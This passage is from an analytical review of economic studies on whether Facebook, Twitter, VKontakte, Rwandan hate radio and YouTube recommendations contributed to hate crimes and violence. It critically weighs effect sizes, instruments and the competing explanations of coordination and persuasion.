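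These striking results rest on very little data. The 3,335 incidents are spread over almost 496,000 combinations of town and week, or one for every 149. At that rate, 313 outages would coincide with about two attacks, so a fall of 70 per cent means one or two fewer attacks. The estimated effect is also larger than the proposed explanation can account for. Cutting a town off from Facebook should cancel the effect of angry posts, a β of 0.37, but the estimated offset is 2.04, more than five times as much. Taken literally, the estimate implies that angry posts made towns with many AfD page users safer than other towns during an outage.

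Müller and Schwarz checked whether chance could have produced the pattern by generating 500 sets of random outages. About 97 per cent of these gave a weaker result than the real outages, and 95 per cent did so in the same test of the Facebook failures. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The analysis also counts the whole week as an outage even if Facebook was down for only part of it, and a 40 per cent fall is a lot to expect from a short interruption.

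Even a reliable estimate would not show whether Facebook increased the total number of attacks. Economists who worked on the Russian study described below point out that German attackers may have moved their crimes to days with more hateful content. A man who would have set fire to a refugee shelter anyway might choose a week when people around him were furious. Weekly data would then show a strong effect of Facebook even though the year's total had not changed.

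### The Nutella page and the 50 per cent figure

The study was famous long before a journal published it. In August 2018 the New York Times called it a "landmark study" in a report on Altena, a small town where a man had attacked refugees after immersing himself in angry Facebook pages. According to the Times, attacks on refugees were about 50 per cent more frequent wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average.

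Critics challenged the 2018 draft's measure of Facebook use. People who use the AfD's page tend to live in right-wing places, so the draft tried to isolate general Facebook use by counting users of the nonpolitical page of the chocolate spread Nutella. The economics blog post Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), drawing on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, called this method suspect. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* doubted that the draft could support such bold claims and noted that no journal had reviewed it.

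The critics have a good case, because the measure of Facebook use relies on few people. Nutella's page had over 32 million likes, but Facebook let researchers identify only people who had posted, commented or liked something on it. Müller and Schwarz found the home towns of 21,915 of them, about five per municipality, and found nobody in 1,276 municipalities. In a small town, two people who had been active on the page could change the town's classification from low to high Facebook use.

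By 2019 the authors had made AfD page users their main measure and Nutella a secondary check. They defended the choice of Nutella by arguing that Germans of every class and region eat it, whereas fans of Bayern Munich or BMW cluster in particular places. They also pointed out that survey data on Facebook use existed only for Germany's 16 federal states. Both measures gave similar results, including for the outages, so the findings don't depend on Nutella alone. But AfD page users are not typical Facebook users, which is the problem Nutella was meant to solve, so the argument depends much more on the outages.

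The 50 per cent figure compares towns with more and less Facebook use. The later equation cannot be used for that comparison, because its town effects remove every constant difference between towns. Its 35 per cent figure measures how much more steeply attacks rise in an angry week, relative to the average number of attacks. Neither figure gives Facebook's share of the violence, which a reader who had seen only "50 per cent more attacks" would probably greatly overestimate. In an interview that Techdirt quotes, the researchers put that share at one-tenth nationally, which would be roughly 330 of the 3,335 incidents.

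Müller and Schwarz concluded in the published version of *Fanning the flames of hate* (2021) that social media "can act as a propagation mechanism" for violent crimes. In 2019, they had written that they did not think it created such crimes "out of thin air".

### Twitter and anti-Muslim crimes in the United States

The number of anti-Muslim hate crimes recorded by the FBI roughly doubled between 2010–2014 and 2015–2017, a period that began with Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) investigated whether Twitter had contributed to the increase. They estimated each county's Twitter use from 475 million tweets with a known location, sent by over four million people.

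A simple comparison links Twitter use to anti-Muslim hate crime after 2015. Before then, such crimes grew no faster in counties with heavy Twitter use than in others. Afterwards, an increase of one standard deviation in Twitter use was associated with 7 per cent more of them a year, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and inflammatory rhetoric* (2023). But heavy Twitter users are not spread randomly across counties. They may live in more liberal counties, which would hide an effect of Twitter, or in counties with more Muslims, and so more potential victims, which would exaggerate it.

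The study used the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changed Twitter use and could have affected hate crime only through that change. Twitter, then a tiny company, put screens showing tweets in the hallways of the music, film and technology festival that March and let visitors join by text message. Daily tweets tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000. Visitors then went home and their friends joined too, so some counties took up Twitter earlier only because people from there had gone to the festival.

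No list shows which counties the visitors came from, so Müller and Schwarz (2022) counted followers of the festival's Twitter account who had joined in March 2007, as they explain in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, a discussion paper version of the study. Counties with many festival fans may be unusual, so they also accounted for followers who had joined in 2006, before the event. The two groups look almost identical in their first names and self-descriptions, but only the number who joined during the festival month predicts how many people in a county used Twitter eight years later.

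Ten per cent more festival sign-ups in a county was associated with about 4.5 per cent more Twitter users in 2015 and a 0.66 per cent larger rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes. If the festival could have influenced hate crime only through Twitter, the extra users must have caused the larger rise. Dividing 0.66 by 4.5 then implies that 10 per cent more Twitter users would make the rise about 1.5 per cent larger. The reported figure of 32 per cent is for a difference of one standard deviation, which here means almost six times as many Twitter users.

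Several checks support the design. Followers of Coachella, Burning Man and other festivals who joined Twitter in March 2007 do not predict hate crimes. The South by Southwest sign-ups do not predict car theft or other property crime, which tweets about Muslims should not affect. They do predict a larger rise in crimes against Hispanics, the other group Trump often attacked.

The 32 per cent estimate is still shaky. Only 155 of about 3,100 counties had any new festival followers in March 2007, so the method relies on an accident that affected one county in twenty. With the fullest set of controls, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 68 per cent. Most counties also recorded no change in anti-Muslim crimes. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every count before taking logs, so the percentage strictly applies to the number of crimes plus one. An increase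 of 32 per cent therefore means about three more crimes in a county with an average of nine, and about a third of a crime in a county with none.

Police records could also be misleading, because Twitter might have made victims more likely to report a crime. A national survey of victims shows no increase in reporting after 2015, but it has no county-level data.

Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, re-ran the analysis and got the same 32 per cent. This makes a computing error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the festival is a valid instrument. They also found that the effect was stronger in urban areas and when they gave more weight to counties with a larger share of Muslims, but weaker when they weighted counties by total population. The original estimate gives a county of 2,000 people the same weight as Los Angeles County, so the weaker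 result suggests that applying 32 per cent to the whole country would overstate Twitter's effect.

### Trump's tweets and his golf

Müller and Schwarz also tested whether Trump's own tweets affected hate crime, which comes closer to measuring exposure to particular content. After his campaign began, anti-Muslim hate crimes tended to be more frequent in the days after he tweeted about Muslims. But a terrorist attack could cause both the tweets and the crimes.

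To test whether Trump's tweets about Muslims led to hate crimes, Müller and Schwarz used the days he played golf as an instrument, since his golfing presumably had no other connection with hate crime. In 2017 he played on 92 days, a quarter of the year. He tweeted about as often on those days as on others, but more negatively about Muslims. Golf days accounted for 15 of his 34 hostile tweets that year. Müller and Schwarz found that hate crimes, mainly vandalism, increased two days after the tweets. Trump's followers also wrote more anti-Muslim messages of their own.

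The paper describes this part of its evidence as suggestive, which seems right, because it covers a single year and the estimate that uses golf is about 18 times as large as the one that does not. Cable channels, especially Fox News, also mentioned Muslims more often after the same tweets, so someone who vandalised a mosque that week may have heard Trump's words on television without ever opening Twitter.

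### VKontakte in Russia

VKontakte, or VK, is Russia's equivalent of Facebook, and in 2011 it had 55 million Russian users to Facebook's 6 million. Pavel Durov founded it in October 2006 while a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so the first users were mostly his fellow students, who came from all over Russia and brought in friends and relatives at home. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) used this history as an instrument for VK use. Among cities that had sent similar numbers of students to the university in earlier and later years, those that happened to send more in Durov's years had more VK users in 2011.

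They combined these data with violent hate crimes in 625 cities between 2007 and 2015, recorded by SOVA, an independent monitoring group in Moscow. They measured how nationalist each city was before VK existed by its 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party.

Across all cities, the estimates show no consistent effect of VK on hate crime, but they are too imprecise to exclude a large one. In the cities where Rodina had done best, 10 per cent more VK users led to 21.7 per cent more hate crimes, while in those where it had done worst the effect was close to zero. The result was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, but it also held for ethnic hate crimes that people committed alone. The same method shows no increase for 2004 to 2006, before VK could have had any influence.

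The American study found a similar pattern. Twitter use was associated with more anti-Muslim crime only in counties where the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremists, had identified a hate group. Tähtinen's suggestive result for Myanmar also fits, since she linked access to conflict only in the region of the Rohingya crisis. Unlike in Russia, the increase in American crimes came entirely from people acting alone, which matters for deciding between coordination and persuasion as explanations.

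The 21.7 per cent figure is for the most nationalist city in the data. It is more than 14 times the American estimate for the same 10 per cent increase in users, which is hard to believe even though one estimate is for an extreme city and the other for an average county. One reason for caution is that the instrument is fairly weak, and weak instruments can badly distort estimates. It scores 16 on the usual test of how well it predicts VK use, below the recommended minimum of 23. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge this and report confidence ranges designed for weak instruments.

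### A model in which only the extremes grow

Bursztyn and colleagues explain their findings with a model of how opinions spread. In each period, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the old one and the opinions of the people they meet, plus a random shock. People meet a cross-section of their city offline. Online, they spend part of their time with people who think exactly as they do. The long-run spread of opinion in a city is then:

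variance = σ² ÷ (1 − (ω + (1 − ω)τh)²)

Here σ² is the variance of the random shocks, ω is the weight people give to their own earlier opinion, τ is the share of their contacts that take place online, and h is the share of online time they spend with like-minded people.

Suppose ω is 0.9 and h is 0.5. If nobody is online, the variance of opinion is 5.3 times that of the shocks. If half of all contacts move online, it rises to 6.9 times. The standard deviation grows by only 15 per cent, but the share of people more than two of the original standard deviations above the average rises from 2.3 to 4.1 per cent. The average opinion stays the same because the opposite extreme grows equally.

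So a network could produce many more potential attackers without changing average opinion, and a poll measuring that average would not detect them. In the United States, the average may even have moved the other way. Fujiwara and others, cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, used the South by Southwest festival to study elections and concluded that Twitter lowered the Republican vote in 2016. If both American findings are right, Twitter reduced Trump's vote while increasing attacks on people he had denounced.

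### Asking Russians about hatred indirectly

To test whether VK had changed opinions, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in the summer of 2018. People may not admit to prejudice, so the researchers used a list experiment. Half of the respondents saw four harmless statements and said only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same four and a fifth, "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." If the first group agreed with 2.00 statements on average and the second with 2.38, 38 per cent of the second group must have agreed with the fifth, although nobody can tell which people they were.

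The actual share was about 38 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent who admitted the feeling when asked directly. The share revealed by the list was 9.5 percentage points higher in cities with 10 per cent more VK users. The estimates were larger for young and less educated people, but these differences could be due to chance.

However, VK did not significantly increase the number of people who admitted to hostility when asked directly, so the gap between private and stated opinion widened. This is evidence against norm change, at least as a reason for people to voice hatred they had kept to themselves. Russians with more exposure to VK seem to have become more hostile and also more careful about saying so. The authors suggest that the network strengthened both extremes, giving xenophobes more allies but also more people to fear.

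The survey result is very large. If the relationship held for bigger differences, doubling the number of VK users would add about 66 percentage points, taking a city that started at 38 per cent above 100. The data are also thin, with a median of 39 respondents per city, divided between the two lists. The main estimate is statistically significant at the 90 per cent level, but not at the customary 95.

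The estimates above come from the February 2024 version, which uses corrected control variables. Some of the same economists developed the method in an earlier study of Russian protests and published a correction to that study in 2023.

### None of these studies isolates ranking

In Germany, Facebook outages cut off the whole site, including groups and event pages as well as the ranked feed, and local internet outages cut off the rest of the internet too. In the United States and Russia, chance events changed how many people used a network. The German count of refugee posts and the American data on Trump's tweets give some evidence about content, but nobody observed which posts any attacker had seen. None of the studies compared people who had the same posts available on the same network but in a different order.

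One German result comes closer than the rest to showing an effect of ranking. The link between angry weeks and attacks was stronger in towns where the AfD page's users received more likes and comments, by about a third for each standard deviation of likes. A ranking formula that rewards engagement might produce this pattern. But keen users might also produce it, because they would spend more time on the page and see more of its posts even in a chronological feed.

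Bursztyn and colleagues' explanation of the Russian results does not depend on ranking. In their model, a social network does harm because people can find others who share their views, and it would do so even if posts appeared in chronological order.

The timing of the American increase supports the same conclusion. The gap in anti-Muslim crime between counties with heavy and light Twitter use appeared in 2015, before ranking had much influence on how posts spread on Twitter. If Twitter did contribute to the first of those crimes, a chronological feed would not have prevented them.

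## Coordination or persuasion: evidence from moderation, shutdowns and radio

The German, American and Russian studies suggest that social networks can add to hate crime, but they don't show how posts lead to attacks. If hateful posts work by persuading people, software that argues well could do similar damage. But if they work by helping hostile people find one another, a chatbot that talks to one user at a time lacks the feature that made the posts dangerous. Economists have investigated how posts and broadcasts lead to violence by studying a German law against online hate, an internet blackout in Myanmar and a radio station that broadcast during the Rwandan genocide.

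### Germany's law against online hate

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became law in October 2017. Platforms with more than two million users in the country faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a user's report. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examines whether the law changed what people wrote and whether it reduced attacks on refugees.

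They collected 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee and scored them with Google software that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. After the law, tweets by followers of the far-right AfD became about 5 per cent less toxic relative to other people's. Among the quarter of users who had been most toxic beforehand, the fall was 19 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is safer to rely on, because people picked for their unusually toxic tweets in one period will on average write milder ones in the next, with or without a law.

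The tone may have become milder more because people grew cautious than because posts were deleted. Twitter received almost 500,000 reports in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby for technology companies, says users' reports under the law led to the removal of just 5,138 posts in one year (CCIA, 2023). That figure apparently covers only posts that the companies would otherwise have left up. If the law removed so few posts, it must have worked mainly by making people more careful, or by changing their idea of what others would tolerate.

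### Attacks after the law

Jiménez Durán and colleagues used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019. They reasoned that a law against online hate should make the most difference where the most people had been reading hateful posts. So they counted the AfD's Facebook followers in 4,466 municipalities and compared how attacks changed after the law in places with many followers and places with few. Attacks fell by a further 1 per cent for each additional standard deviation of AfD followers per inhabitant.

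Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in both kinds of place. The AfD entered parliament at almost the same time, after the September 2017 election, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because attacks rose in municipalities with more AfD voters relative to elsewhere. Neither the number of Facebook users in a municipality nor its broadband access made a difference, so the finding concerns exposure to particular content rather than access to a platform. The finding doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the companies may have deleted hateful posts, shown them to fewer people, or both.

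The figure of 1 per cent understates the fall in attacks, which is nearer 7 per cent. The study measures attacks on a scale that approximates percentages when counts are large, but the average municipality had only 0.14 incidents a quarter. Going from no attack to one raises this scale by 0.88, so the estimated fall of 0.009 means about one fewer attack per 100 municipalities each quarter, compared with an average of 14.

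A larger effect is not necessarily more convincing. The researchers consider a 1 per cent fall in attacks plausible because AfD followers' tweets had become 5 per cent less toxic. In their earlier German study, one standard deviation more AfD page users was associated with a 10 per cent higher chance of an attack in a given week. If attacks respond in proportion to toxicity, a 5 per cent drop in toxicity should reduce them by half a per cent. A fall of 7 per cent would mean that the law also removed something the toxicity score misses, or that something else was reducing attacks in these places.

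A separate estimate compares Germany with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of 21 other countries that had closely matched Germany's hate crime rate up to 2017. From 2018 to 2020, Germany had about 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 people each year than this average, or about 250 fewer a year nationwide. The estimate includes hate crimes against people other than refugees.

The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other countries, as if it had passed the law instead, and Germany's fall stood out most of the 22. The p-value, the probability of so striking a result by chance, was therefore one in 22, or 0.045, the lowest possible with 22 countries. Some country has to come first, so the test is weak evidence by itself. Lithuania makes up 55 per cent of the comparison and is an odd match for Germany, but leaving it out doesn't change the result. Homicides, which the law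 should not have affected, showed no clear fall.

### Did the law stop groups from organising?

If the law worked by disrupting coordination, it should have prevented more attacks by groups than by individuals. Jiménez Durán and colleagues read the descriptions of the incidents and found that the estimated effect was twice as large for attacks with several perpetrators. They take this as support for the coordination explanation and cite the similar result in the Russian study of VK.

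The evidence for coordination is weak. The descriptions gave the number of attackers in only 9 per cent of cases, which may mostly be those in which someone saw the attackers or the police caught them. Before the law, group attacks in this subset averaged 0.01 on the study's scale and lone attacks less than 0.005, so a fall in group attacks that was twice as large in absolute terms may be no larger in proportion. The law also reduced attacks by lone perpetrators, who had nobody to coordinate with. Although the most toxic users wrote fewer threats after the law, AfD followers' tweets about refugees became no less threatening.

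To test for persuasion, the researchers used a large German household survey that asked the same people in 2016 and 2018 about refugees, for example whether they were good for the economy or for the respondent's own area. People who used social media at least once a week did not become more favourable towards refugees than people who used it less often. The researchers concluded that changing attitudes were unlikely to be the main reason for the fall in attacks.

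This null result is strong for social media users as a whole. It rests on about 18,000 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes any increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share of favourable answers. But most people who use social media every week do not regularly read hatred against refugees. If 2 per cent of them did, and the law made that group's answers 10 points more favourable, the average for all users would rise by only 0.2 points, too little for the survey to distinguish from zero. Among roughly 1,300 AfD supporters, the starting level was 16 per cent, and the interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 3.1. The survey therefore rules out a broad change in attitudes, but not persuasion among the few people who might attack a refugee shelter.

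Norm change could explain the same findings. A man who sees fewer posts calling refugees scum may conclude that his neighbours would not applaud an attack. He might then stay at home without liking refugees any better, and he would be especially reluctant to suggest an attack to friends. The survey would miss this because respondents gave their own opinions, not their impressions of other people's. Jiménez Durán and colleagues mention norm change as a possible reason why Twitter users softened their language, but they don't test it as an explanation for the fall in attacks. Their account of coordination also overlaps with norm change, since it includes learning whether others are willing to use violence.

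In a later summary, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) credit the law with "disrupting the channels that turn hatred into violence", which would fit either coordination or persuasion. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán also acknowledge in *Moderating Without Censuring* that it is uncertain whether the law would work elsewhere.

### Myanmar's blackout of 2021

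In February 2021 Myanmar's army seized power, and opponents of the coup used Facebook to announce protests and document abuses. Six weeks later the regime ordered phone companies to block mobile data nationwide. In *Technology of liberation or control?*, Fertig used the blackout to estimate how much the internet had contributed to protest and violence. He used a map of mobile signals to calculate how many people in each township had reliable access, then compared the changes in protest and violence between well-connected and poorly connected townships.

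Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about a quarter. Protests fell by a further 8 to 9 per cent for every additional 10,000 connected people in a township. Armed clashes and attacks on civilians showed no such pattern.

The fall in protests is good evidence that the blackout disrupted coordination, because the army's opponents had lost a way of telling one another where to meet and are unlikely to have changed their minds about the coup within weeks. But other measures may have contributed. Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021) reports that the army was also banning platforms, changing the law and crushing street protests. If soldiers cracked down hardest in well-connected towns, some of the fall that the comparison attributes to the blackout would be due to the crackdown.

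The result for violence is harder to interpret. An army can organise an attack through its own communications, so the blackout was a poor test of whether a civilian mob needs Facebook. A blackout can also hide an increase in attacks, because if fewer witnesses can report them, the records may show no change. Before the coup, the government had cut off internet access in parts of Rakhine and Chin, where residents had used social media to document alleged army abuses, according to Coda Story's *Myanmar says its internet blackout is for "the people." Research suggests otherwise*.

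The effect on protest did not last. During later shutdowns, Facebook activity again fell most in well-connected townships, but protests no longer fell most there. By then the army was arresting people for political posts, and Fertig thinks its opponents had stopped discussing politics online. Network access helped them coordinate only while they dared to do so in public. *Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a summary of the research by Innovations for Poverty Action, adds that internet access was associated in the long run with more political violence and more military control. This does not show that access caused either, and Tähtinen found no general link between access and ethnic conflict in the same country.

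Governments imposed nearly 300 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, often in the name of preventing unrest. Even with a well-timed shutdown, it is hard to separate the effects of news, organisation and hate speech, because a shutdown removes them all at once, as the Facebook outages in Germany did. A fall in attacks could come from losing any of the three. Attacks may also stay level because people lose both inflammatory rumours and the reports that would have corrected them, and the two effects cancel out.

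### Hate radio in Rwanda

A radio station sends everyone the same programme, so its effects on listeners don't depend on a recommender. Hutu extremists with close ties to the government founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in Rwanda in July 1993. During the genocide of April to July 1994, in which at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority died, the station called Tutsis cockroaches, demanded their extermination and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people.

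Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how many people took part in the killing because of these broadcasts. Rwanda is very hilly, so two neighbouring villages could differ in reception just because a hill blocked the signal to one of them. He used terrain maps to calculate what share of each of 1,065 villages the signal reached, then compared villages in the same commune, a local district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by counting prosecutions in local courts, which had charged about 77,000 people with organised violence, mostly as members of militias, and about 433,000 with individual violence.

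Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69 per cent more participants than villages with none. Few villages had full reception, so a more realistic comparison is an increase of one standard deviation, which raised participation by 12 to 13 per cent. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a much less extreme station, had no significant effect, which suggests that the content mattered rather than radio as such. Adding up the estimates, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10 per cent of the total.

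The station accounted for 29 per cent of militia violence and 6.5 per cent of individual violence. Most of its effect on the militias occurred outside the villages that could hear it. When reception was better in villages within 10 kilometres, more people joined militia attacks, even if their own village had no signal. These spillovers account for about 16,000 militia members, compared with 6,000 whom the station influenced in their own villages. The size of the spillovers is uncertain, as a one-standard-deviation increase in reception in nearby villages raised militia participation by somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. Reception in nearby villages had no such effect on individual violence.

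### Objections from interviews and listening habits

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 confessed perpetrators, and most said that local leaders or other men had recruited them in person. He also noted that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Those explicit calls for extermination can't have caused the deaths that preceded them, though the station's earlier programmes could have. Straus still thought RTLM had spurred on some hard-liners, who then went from house to house gathering others. Yanagizawa-Drott cites the same interviews as support for his own findings, because recruiters who cross into the next village would produce the spillovers he found.

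Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that measuring reception does not show who listened. About a third of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only a fifth of people had reception. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe men taking portable radios to the fields, and in Rwanda many fields lie on slopes where the signal is better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then came down and told people what he had heard.

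If villages with poor reception heard nearly as much radio as the rest, the study's measure of exposure is inaccurate, but random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The objection would undermine the study's conclusion only if listening hardly differed between villages, because something other than listening would then have to explain why villages with a clear signal had more killers. Danning does not identify what that might be.

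He also tested whether reception data helped to predict participation in villages he had left out when fitting the model, and they did not. This lowers confidence in the result, but a real cause can be a poor predictor. Participation varied widely between villages for many reasons, so a factor that changes it by 12 per cent can easily be too small to improve the predictions. Danning concedes that an estimate of 10 per cent is modest and does not entirely contradict the interviews. It is reasonable to conclude that RTLM added to the killing, and to treat the figure of 51,000 as a rough guess.

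### Why a broadcast can coordinate people

A public message can lead to violence without making anyone more hostile. Suppose 100 men in a village would each join an attack only if they expected at least 50 others to come. If each man gets a private letter calling for the attack, he doesn't know whether the others got one, so he stays home. If a radio station they all listen to broadcasts the same message, each man knows that the others heard it and that they know he did. Theorists call this shared awareness common knowledge. All 100 may then join the attack, even though their feelings about their neighbours haven't changed.

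Two earlier versions of the RTLM study, also called *Propaganda and Conflict*, relied on this idea. In the first, Yanagizawa (2009) modelled the broadcasts as a public signal about what people stood to gain or lose from violence. Yanagizawa-Drott (2012) proposed that mass media can increase participation by helping people coordinate, in addition to any effect of the content.

One pattern in the final data fits this account. Militia violence hardly rose with reception while few people in a village could hear the station, then rose sharply once most could. If the broadcasts simply persuaded people, participation would more naturally rise with each additional listener. However, the estimates at each level of reception are imprecise, and neighbours who had all heard the same propaganda could also have talked one another into believing it. Yanagizawa-Drott says he can't separate these explanations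 with his data.

RTLM also made clear to listeners that the new government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and would treat Hutus who refused as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was real, as militias and soldiers killed thousands of moderate Hutus. A man could therefore join the killing out of greed or fear once he learned what the authorities allowed and demanded. A far-right page in Germany could not credibly promise its readers that they would go unpunished, so the Rwandan estimate is a poor guide to the effect of the same words in a country whose police arrest attackers.

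Ranked feeds are less public than radio. Each user sees a different selection and can't be sure what the neighbours have seen, although counts of likes and shares give some idea. A conversation with a chatbot is even more private, like the letter in the example. It could persuade a man to want an attack, but it would not assure him that others would join in, unless he had other reasons to think that many people were hearing the same thing.

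### Weighing the three routes

Coordination is the explanation with the best evidence, but much of that evidence comes from groups such as Rwandan militias and Burmese protesters, who were already organised or already in the streets. It explains hate crime in rich countries less well. In the United States, the increase in hate crime associated with Twitter came entirely from people acting alone, and in Russia, VK's effect extended to lone attackers.

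Persuasion of whole populations has the least support, but persuasion of a susceptible minority remains quite possible, and one Rwandan result is hard to explain without it. RTLM's effect on participation was only about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was one standard deviation (6 percentage points) higher. Coordination alone should not produce this difference, because people without schooling can tell just as well as others that their neighbours have heard a broadcast. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers, which implies that listeners' beliefs mattered. In the indirect survey in Russia, private hostility was also higher where more people used VK, although that estimate was implausibly large.

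Researchers have hardly tested norm change, so the lack of evidence for it is only weak evidence against it. The Russian survey found no increase in openly admitted hostility, which is evidence against one form of norm change. But a person can misjudge what their town would accept without admitting their hatred to an interviewer. To detect this, a survey would have to ask people what they think their neighbours approve of, before and after a change in what they see online, and none of the studies of attacks did so.

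The routes can also work in sequence. In the account that best fits Rwanda, the station convinced or emboldened a few local hard-liners, who then recruited other men face to face, including men who had never heard the station.

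## Audits and browsing records: who is shown extreme content

Like RTLM in Rwanda, a recommender could do harm through a small number of people if it kept showing extremist material to the few users open to it, even if everyone else saw none. Researchers have studied who sees such material on YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, and whether they found it themselves or the software recommended it.

### Two ways to find out what people see

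An audit tests a recommender from outside by recording what it recommends under different conditions. Many audits, such as *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), use "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate users. Researchers can run hundreds of them and change one thing at a time, but a simple script may click on videos in ways no person would.

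Browsing records come from volunteers who let researchers log the pages they visit. The records capture real behaviour, but usually not the recommendations that the volunteers ignored.

Neither audits nor browsing records alone show how much a recommender matters. Suppose a sock puppet follows YouTube's suggestions and one video in ten is extremist. A real user with the same tastes might have found two in ten through searches and subscriptions. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues argue that the recommender is responsible only for extreme viewing beyond what the user would have chosen anyway.

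### Extremist channels on YouTube

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube between July and December 2020 and what the site recommended beside each video. Using lists by academics and groups that monitor hate, the researchers classed 290 channels as extremist, including that of the white supremacist David Duke. They classed another 322 as "alternative", the most prominent being Joe Rogan's.

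Only 6 per cent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on these channels. That 0.6 per cent is about seven people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a very small group clearly did most of the watching.

Many of the viewers had been hostile to women or minorities before the study began. Most participants had answered questions about sexism and race in 2018. The researchers estimated that a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch extremist channels for about five seconds a week, and one with the highest score for 51 minutes. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of views of these channels. Nearly half of these views came from outside YouTube, such as through a link on another site, but so did 41 per cent of views of ordinary videos.

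Chen and colleagues also measured how often YouTube led people down a "rabbit hole". They counted a view only if someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without being subscribed to any channel of that type. Such views of extremist channels made up 0.002 per cent of all video visits and involved 1 per cent of participants.

These figures are less reassuring when compared with the number of people who saw extremist videos at all. Such videos made up 0.5 per cent of views, so about one extremist view in 250 came through a rabbit hole. Only 6 per cent of participants ever watched an extremist channel, so roughly one in six of those who did had reached one through a rabbit hole at least once. Devoted fans did most of the viewing, and YouTube's suggestions account for very little of it, but they may matter more for how people first come across such channels.

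The software also suggested more extremist videos to those fans, as 41 per cent of the suggestions beside a video from an extremist channel led to another extremist video.

### Bots that copy real users

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of users' choices from the effect of YouTube's recommender. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The others followed fixed rules, such as always clicking the top suggestion in the sidebar or picking a random video from the homepage.

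On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people with centrist tastes and widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. People who had just watched several far-right videos in a row also went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

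This is good evidence that YouTube in 2023 did not push passive viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence that the recommender had no part in what the heaviest viewers watched. Suppose two of the 20 suggestions beside a video are far-right. A bot choosing at random will pick one of them a tenth of the time, while a person looking for such videos may pick one every time. The method attributes the whole difference to the person's preference, even though YouTube suggested the same two videos to both.

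### Watch histories and support for violence

Partisan viewing is very different from violence. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) studied something closer to violence in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. In 2021 and 2022, they asked 1,100 Americans whether they would back organisations that broke the law or used violence for causes they believed in. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose support had risen sharply with those of 286 whose views had hardly changed.

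The videos that the first group watched scored 7 per cent higher for angry language and 13 per cent higher for language of grievance. But the anger in their videos fell by 31 per cent between the first and last quarters of the year, which does not fit well with the idea that angry videos were radicalising them. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the results, because they treat thousands of random draws from the histories as independent even though they come from only 52 people.

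Chandio and Nithyanand found that when the first group's favourite channels became angrier, the videos the group watched tended to become angrier about three days later. The reverse also happened, which suggests a feedback loop between producers and viewers. However, most of these were news channels, including CNN and Fox News, so events such as the invasion of Ukraine could have made both angrier. The data covered what people watched but not what they were recommended, so the study can't show whether ranking played a part.

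### Hostile tweets that users did not want

It is harder to argue that Twitter merely gives people what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, found more animosity towards political opponents in the ranked feed than in a chronological one. In February 2023, 806 American users let the researchers collect the top ten tweets from each feed, then rated them all in random order.

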